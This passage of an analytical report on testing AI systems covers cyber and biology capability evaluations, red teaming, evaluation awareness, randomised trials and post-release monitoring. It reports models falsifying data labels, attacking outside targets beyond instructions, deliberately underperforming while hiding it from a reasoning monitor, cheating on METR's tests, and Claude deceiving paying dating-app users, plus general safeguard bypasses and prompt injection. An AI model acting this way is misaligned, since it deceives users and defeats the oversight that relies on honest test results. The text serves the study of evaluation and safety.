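The effort testers put in can affect the result. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's hacking skills for OpenAI and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, with up to 64 helper agents and many hours to work. Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. The targets differed, so effort may not explain the whole gap, but Irregular's tests alone would have made Astra look less dangerous.

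Tests can also overstate a skill. Astra scored 100% on a public test of attacks on known software flaws, even at its lowest effort setting. OpenAI suspects that Astra remembered some of the flaws from its training data, and built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after that data's cutoff date. Astra still did much better on the new version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

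### Novices in a laboratory

OpenAI's biology questions are useful only if a model that answers them well would also help a beginner in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in the largest public trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The organisers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how someone would produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff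 who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). There were hints of a benefit on other measures. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the organisers tracked, more people in the group with models reached the step.

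Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical analysis that they hadn't planned in advance. It suggested that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made success moderately less likely or more than twice as likely.

The trial is much weaker evidence than "no effect" suggests. Its organisers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had truly doubled the odds of success.

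The study gives some idea why models that outscore experts on written tests helped so little. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those who had them never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

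The result supports only the claim that chatbots from mid-2025 probably did not multiply a typical beginner's success on such tasks by more than about two and a half. It can't show that a 2026 model is safe to release. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of worst-case risk, because models, users' skill and the tools built around the models all keep improving. They also tested no trained biologists, who could have caught the wrong sequences.

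But a newer model's higher test scores don't overturn the trial's result either. Astra scored 55.8% in virology, far above the experts' average of 22.1%, yet models were already beating experts on such tests when the trial took place. Only another trial could show whether Astra helps beginners where the older models didn't. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change its decision to treat Astra as High.

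### A simulated attack on a company network

In cybersecurity, testers can observe the dangerous act itself, rather than a stand-in, by letting a model attack a network that exists only for the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours.

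AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. About a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to an AISI post quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

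Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Even if the two versions were equally good, a gap as large as 3 successes versus 6 could occur about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, provides better evidence of progress. The earlier version couldn't finish it, but the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

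The exact success rate matters less for judging danger than the fact that the model succeeded at all, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. A real company might notice the first attempt and shut the attacker out, but AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

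A failed attempt is harder to interpret. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower, so its failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Performance on these simulations was also still improving when the model reached the test's limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), so an attacker willing to pay for more computing might do better.

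Such results go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI couldn't tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

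### Red teaming in a system card

Capability tests show what a model could do for someone who gets past its safeguards, and red teaming shows how hard it is to get past them. OpenAI used other AI models as attackers to write prompts meant to trick Astra into giving harmful help. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed test set came from an attacker kept out of Astra's training, as a precaution in case Astra learned to recognise only the attacks used in its training.

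In OpenAI's tests of this kind for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate the newer model's improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed test set to defeat earlier models, which were therefore bound to do worse. The tests in that set also leave out the filters used in the actual product, so they understate the protection of the whole system.

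Red teams also test for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an AI agent that reads it. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. Gray Swan, which specialises in such testing, used 1,810 attacks from its public contests to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work. The estimated chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

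The two tests used different attacks, but repetition alone can turn a very low attack success rate into a high one. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 3% after 15 attempts and 88% after 1,000. A lab therefore needs to estimate how many attempts an attacker can make. It can keep that number low on its own service by banning accounts, but it can't limit attempts on a model whose weights it has published.

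Human experts outside the labs can still bypass models' safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's red team found a general bypass of GPT-5.5's safeguards that obtained prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, and says that for some kinds of request, breaking one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking the other's. AISI nevertheless found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, which suggests that red teaming is better at measuring the effort an attack takes than at showing that no attack exists.

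Testers also look for harm that a model causes without a malicious user. For the Astra system card, AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated setting where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using it. Because a small change in wording cut the failure rate by a factor of about 30, no single rate describes how Astra will behave for customers who write their own instructions.

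### Failures too rare to find

Some failures are so rare that ordinary testing will probably miss them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had Astra label data in a simulated research project. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs with Astra, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

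The rough limit applied to Larch's tests, 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure, is called the rule of three. If a model fails in a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a lab needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. Even that may not be enough for a popular product. If people hold a million conversations a day with Larch, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten failures a day.

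Apollo also ran the labelling task 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm false labels would do, and Astra falsified none. By the rule of three, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1 in 6,700. Running one task many times gives a precise estimate for that task with those prompts, but reveals little about the thousands of other things people will ask the model to do.

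The rule also holds only if the tester notices every failure. OpenAI used an automated monitor to check Astra's behaviour on 54,218 simulated coding tasks, and it flagged no case of the most serious kind, in which a harmful action is part of a broader plan. The rule puts the rate of such cases below about 1 in 18,000 if the monitor would catch all of them, but the limit doubles to about 1 in 9,000 if it would catch only half.

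Labs can catch some rare failures before release by searching for them instead of waiting for them to appear. Red teamers may find in an afternoon a failure that random conversations would produce once in ten million. But they can't tell from this how often the failure would happen in normal use, because they chose the conditions that cause it.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. That assumption is doubtful because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In an experimental training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. In Apollo's later tests of Astra, the model's written reasoning included references to being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for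 GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment (whether it pursues what its developers intend), partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

Even these figures may be too low, because they include only awareness that the model puts into words. Astra is much better than its predecessors at controlling what appears in its reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, it followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on reasoning of similar length.

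This ability could also undermine tests of dangerous skills. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of hazardous knowledge, and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't claim that Astra would do this without being told to, but concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried.

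Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's cybersecurity exercises, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had rightly concluded that they were fake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence that it is dangerous in the real world. But AISI points out that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. A model that is willing to attack fake targets could therefore attack a real one by mistake.

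METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

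| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill that the test wasn't designed to measure. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, where METR most needed it. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other scores supplied by OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities.

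METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have detected something worse. It says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This seems right, because a clean result is reassuring only if the testers have reason to believe they would have seen a problem.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Tests can overstate a risk or miss one. In the biology trial, models with impressive scores gave beginners little measurable help, while the GPT-4o update that flattered users had passed OpenAI's launch tests.

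### Tests built from real conversations

Labs can make tests more realistic by using what people actually ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. An unreleased model wrote the next reply, and automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The researchers used the proportion of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release.

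Unlike most tests, this one can be checked against real use. After OpenAI released each model, Williams and colleagues applied the same graders to real conversations and compared the results with the forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For three of the models, they made the forecasts in retrospect. For the fourth, GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

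The forecasts were usually right about the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's standard test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, was right in 7 (54%), little better than chance.

The simulations were less good at predicting how common each kind of misbehaviour would be. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. A lab most needs forecasts for these categories, but it learns which ones they are only after release.

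The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model games the measures its training rewards. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behave differently. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. If they are right, better engineering could fix much of the problem, though OpenAI still has to show this with a future release.

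Another advantage of the simulation is that models rarely recognise it as a test. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, models showed evaluation awareness about as often in the simulation as in real use. The advantage is smaller for agents, whose work involves files and tools that the lab has to recreate. When OpenAI simulated coding work by its own staff, Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which was done by several models.

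In that simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This suggests that Astra's improvement isn't only a result of behaving better when it detects a test, though again OpenAI could remove only the tasks in which a model stated its awareness.

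Labs usually can't share private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat these tests exactly. They can approximate them with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI found that tests using WildChat predicted real failure rates surprisingly well, although Williams and colleagues describe these predictions as weaker than those from private data.

Tests of this kind can't replace the search for extreme risks. The conversations come from people who were using an older model, so they leave out what people will try only when a more capable model is available. Williams and colleagues also excluded business customers and developers who use the API. A sample of ordinary chats is unlikely to include the patient attacker the lab fears most. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents the method as an addition to targeted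 evaluations and red teaming.

Forecasts of extreme risks are also much harder to check. Calculator hacking turned up often enough in real use for Williams and colleagues to measure its rate and discover that they had underestimated it. If a lab underestimates how much its model helps someone make a biological weapon, it might learn of the error only from an attack.

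## Trials of effects on people and their work

Randomised trials can help show whether people who use an AI system end up better off, which its test scores don't measure. Chance decides who gets the system, so later differences between the groups are probably due to it. Hong and colleagues used this method to check whether AI gives dangerous help in biology. Others have used it to study medical care, programming, loneliness and persuasion.

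### A second opinion for clinicians in Nairobi

At Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build AI Consult, which checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

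*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI decision-support tool introduced at 15 Penda clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic, so 57 had it and 49 did not. Physicians who didn't know which visits involved the tool then graded the notes from 5,666 visits. After a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool, those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is about 55 fewer visits with a diagnostic error in every 1,000.

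OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and chose the physicians who did the grading. Those physicians graded only the notes, without seeing patients. This is a concern because clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), and a fuller note can make the same care look better. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

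A second trial at Penda made patients' health the main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 of their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. Failure could mean a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death, among other outcomes.

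After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before the adjustment, failures were slightly more common with the tool. The direction probably changed because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients but only 401 of the other group's. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, but didn't mention the unadjusted result.

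The trial makes a large effect unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better, but patients didn't clearly benefit. One reason may be that clinicians often didn't take the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 safe and appropriate and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 195. During the earlier rollout, Penda had coached its clinicians and shown them how they ranked against colleagues. The second trial added no such pressure, so it may be a better guide to what happens when a clinic simply switches the tool on.

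### Programmers who thought they were faster

All 36 clinicians who answered Korom and colleagues' survey said AI Consult had improved the care they gave. A trial with programmers gives some reason to distrust such self-reports.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in which METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour. The programmers worked on large public software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

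The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

Other experiments had found that AI made programmers faster, by 56% in one case, but Becker and colleagues point out that these used artificial tasks. In the 56% experiment, participants wrote a very basic web server, a kind of program that probably appears many times in models' training data. METR's participants were maintaining code they knew well, in projects averaging over a million lines with strict standards for any change. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not apply to beginners or new projects, and that it doesn't apply to later models. They looked at 21 possible explanations for the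 slowdown and found evidence for five, several of them specific to this setting.

The gap between how fast the programmers believed they worked and their recorded times is the part of the result most likely to last. A lab that asks its customers or its own engineers how much time a model saves them could conclude that it saves time when it actually slows them down.

METR followed up in February 2026, after AI tools had changed a great deal. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that METR warned of selection effects in the new data and described part of it as "very weak evidence". Selection effects arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out in a way that distorts the result. For example, if programmers who rely heavily on AI refuse to join a trial that might take it away, the trial will miss the people whom AI helps most. The follow-up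 is therefore inconclusive about whether newer tools speed up programmers like those in the first trial.

### Loneliness and dependence

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Seven of the researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The team randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

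People who spent more time each day with the chatbot were more emotionally dependent on it, lonelier and saw less of other people by the end of the study. The random assignment doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but they couldn't adjust for everything that happened afterwards, such as a break-up in the second week that might have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

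The random assignment allows comparisons between the kinds of chatbot. In the March 2025 version, people who used the engaging voice finished 0.03 points less lonely than people who used text, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.11 points less dependent, on a scale from 1 to 5. People given personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier than those with a free choice of topic, though slightly less dependent.

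These differences are tiny, and they are harder to interpret because Fang and colleagues compared people as if everyone had spent the same time with the chatbot. The engaging voice kept people talking for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If a voice harms people by holding their attention for longer, a comparison at equal time leaves out the harm the lab is looking for.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain the fall. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and most had never used a companion chatbot, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to one for hours every night.

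### Persuading strangers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI can change people's minds better than skilled humans. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work. Across four experiments, 6,923 people recruited online each held one or more text conversations with a randomly assigned persuader, either an AI model or a person. They weren't told which.

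In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did.

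The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A conversation's persuasiveness correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in it, and less closely with the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

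This suggests two remedies. A lab could slow its chatbot down and shorten the answers, but that would also make it less useful for people who want a long answer quickly. Or it could make the chatbot's claims more accurate, which would help the public but might leave the chatbot just as persuasive.

In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

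Most of these effects had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those from the policy experiments who replied, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donors got a new £1 to divide, and whether they had earlier talked to the AI, a canvasser or neither made no detectable difference to how they divided it.

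The trial measured an ability, and whether that ability does harm depends on who uses it and for what. Moving money to a children's charity is usually thought a good thing, but a fraudster could use the same skill to do harm.

### Results that come after the launch

None of these trials could have told a lab whether to release the model it tested, because the model was already on sale. By October 2026, newer models from the same developers had overtaken all of those below:

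| Trial | When it ran | Main models | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | GPT-4o | March 2025 |
| Korom and colleagues | January to April 2025 | GPT-4o | July 2025 |
| Becker and colleagues | February to June 2025 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 |
| Agweyu and colleagues | April to July 2025 | GPT-4o, May 2025 release | Summer 2026 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | October 2025 to May 2026 | Six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | June 2026 |

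The second Penda trial had the longest wait for results. PATH (2025), the global health non-profit that sponsored it, announced it in March 2025, about 15 months before the results came out. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a modest benefit. This one enrolled its 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, and at that pace enrolling 139,000 would take more than three years.

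A late result can still be useful, because some findings concern people more than models. Clinicians may still ignore good advice when a better model gives it, and programmers may still misjudge their own speed. A product can also outlast the model inside it. Penda designed AI Consult so that another model could replace GPT-4o. In July 2026, a Penda clinician told Michigan Public that the tool had alerted her to a baby's heart defect a few months earlier.

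AI Consult is also the clearest case of a trial changing a product. In the first month of the rollout, Penda's staff watched clinicians use it and found that the advice often arrived too late to be useful, because the system was handling so many requests at once. They rebuilt it to answer in under three seconds on average and stopped it from asking for tests that the clinics didn't offer. After these changes and the coaching, the share of the AI group's visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%.

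The early faults may have mattered a great deal. During that first month, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced red alerts. The clinician may never have seen them, because alerts weren't yet reliably visible.

However, Penda made these repairs because its staff were watching the tool in use, and it didn't wait for the comparison between the two groups. Mateen is now working to spread the tool to other countries, although the second trial found no clear benefit to patients. It is harder to identify any product that changed because of the trials of loneliness, persuasion or programming.

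### Effects on people outside the trial

A trial compares people who got the system with people who didn't, so it can miss effects that spread from one group to the other. At Penda, both groups worked in the same clinics, and one clinician said that the improvement in notes had spread to colleagues without AI. If so, the trials understated the tool's usefulness. Harm can spread in the same way. If someone spends their evenings with a chatbot and stops calling a friend, the friend may be lonelier too, but only the chatbot's user fills in the questionnaire.

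The effects of persuasion on society are even harder to predict from experiments on individuals. In the experiments, one persuader talked to one person who was paid to take part. In an election, both sides could use AI, and their efforts might partly cancel out, or the better-funded campaign might be able to hold far more conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that influence could pass to the companies that build the models, which could decide what positions their models argue for. The average effect of individual conversations can't show which of these would happen. Effects on employment are also hard to predict from individual results, because they depend on what whole industries do.

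### Comparing a missed diagnosis with loneliness

Even perfect trials would leave a lab with results it can't simply add up. GPT-4o powered both AI Consult and the chatbot that Fang and colleagues studied. The measured benefit of AI Consult was 55 fewer visits with a diagnostic error per 1,000. The measured harm of the chatbot was a rise in loneliness of 0.03 points among people given personal topics.

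Korom and colleagues calculate that using AI Consult in all of Penda's 400,000 yearly visits would avoid about 22,000 diagnostic errors. If a million people elsewhere (an invented figure) took up personal conversations with the chatbot over the same year, their loneliness scores would rise by a combined 30,000 points. On these two effects alone, the model would do more good than harm only if avoiding one diagnostic error mattered at least as much as preventing 1.4 points of loneliness, nearly half the range of the loneliness scale. With ten million such users, the threshold would be about 14 points.

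Someone has to judge how bad a diagnostic error is compared with loneliness, because no trial can determine that. The answer surely depends on the error, since some errors delay the treatment of a rash and others miss a heart defect. Health economists sometimes convert different outcomes into years of healthy life, but someone still has to decide how many healthy years one point on a loneliness scale is worth.

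The sum also assumes that small harms to many people add up to a large one. Probably nobody would notice a change of 0.03 points, but someone who thinks that only the total matters will count 30,000 points as a serious loss. Someone who compares people one at a time will say that a child with an undiagnosed heart defect has a stronger claim than any single chatbot user, however many users there are. The exchange may also be unfair, because the patient in Nairobi benefits while the lonelier user gets nothing from it and never agreed to it.

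A lab that keeps control of its model can often avoid this comparison. It can supply the clinics and separately change how its chatbot handles personal conversations, so the benefit in Nairobi doesn't justify leaving the chatbot unchanged. Publishing the weights makes it much harder for a lab to separate the two uses.

Some trade-offs remain within a single use, but these are easier to judge. In the first Penda study, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without. Longer visits and fewer errors both affect Penda's own patients and staff, so Penda can ask them whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

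## Evidence from systems in use

Trials follow people who have agreed to take part, usually for a few weeks. A lab has to observe a system after release to find out how everyone else uses it. Iterative deployment depends on this observation, because a lab has to notice problems to learn from them.

### The misuse OpenAI didn't expect

OpenAI opened its API to developers in June 2020. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what OpenAI staff learned from almost two years of real use. They had prepared for the risks that research had predicted, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model that writes code. They caught hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3, but for a much wider range of purposes than these. Some promoted dubious medical products with spam, and others role-played racist fantasies.

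The mistaken forecast had led OpenAI to cap the length of the text its models could produce, because people who ran influence operations used to write long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that such caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

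OpenAI admits that it was slower to act on misuse it had no clear policy for. It also found that academic safety tests left out kinds of output it had come to associate with misuse, such as erotic content. It built its own classifiers to detect these kinds of output, then used them to filter the training data for later models.

This is good evidence that a lab's list of threats can be wrong, but weaker evidence about which misuse is most common. OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and a spammer who sends thousands of similar adverts is easier to notice than a propagandist who writes a few careful posts. The original fear also had some basis. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes four case studies of covert influence operations, and in August 2026 the company announced another in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

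### From single messages to groups of accounts

Labs monitor deployed systems in several ways, which differ mainly in how much use they examine at once. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise prohibited content, check a message or a conversation and can block a reply immediately. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a newer kind of classifier that monitors activity inside the model and helps interrupt violations as they happen.

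Classifiers are good at finding the faults they were trained to find. User reports can reveal others, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. But users report only what bothers them, and many people don't mind flattery.

Investigators look at whole accounts, or groups of accounts that seem to have the same owner. Labs also hold retrospective reviews, in which staff ask what they should have noticed sooner about an incident or a major launch.

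A fraud described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows why checking individual messages isn't enough. A company ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for American users, who paid to keep talking. About three-quarters of the profiles were personas run by Anthropic's model Claude. The rest belonged to gig workers, who handled video calls and other tasks Claude couldn't do. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks and was instructed never to admit that it was automated.

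Each exchange looked like ordinary companion role play, which Anthropic's customers may offer. Neither the payments nor the deception was visible within a conversation. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

### How Clio summarises conversations

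Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns across many conversations without having staff read them. Suppose a baker asks Claude to help her complain to a supplier about a late delivery of flour. Clio would handle her conversation in five steps:

1. Clio extracts "facets", or attributes, of the conversation. It can count the messages directly. For other facets, a model answers a question such as what the user wanted. Here it might write "drafting a complaint to a supplier", leaving out the names.
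2. Another model turns this answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters settle. The baker probably ends up among people complaining to airlines and landlords.
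3. A model examines a sample from each cluster and gives the cluster a title and a summary, such as "Write complaint letters to businesses".
4. Clio arranges the thousands of small clusters under broader headings, such as business correspondence.
5. Staff explore the clusters on a map or in a tree, and can colour them by another facet, such as language.

Clio protects privacy in four ways. In steps 1 and 3, the models have instructions to omit private details. Clio also drops any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes summaries that still contain private information, including details that would identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people. When Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. But Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026)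 examines how an attacker might extract private information from summaries like Clio's.
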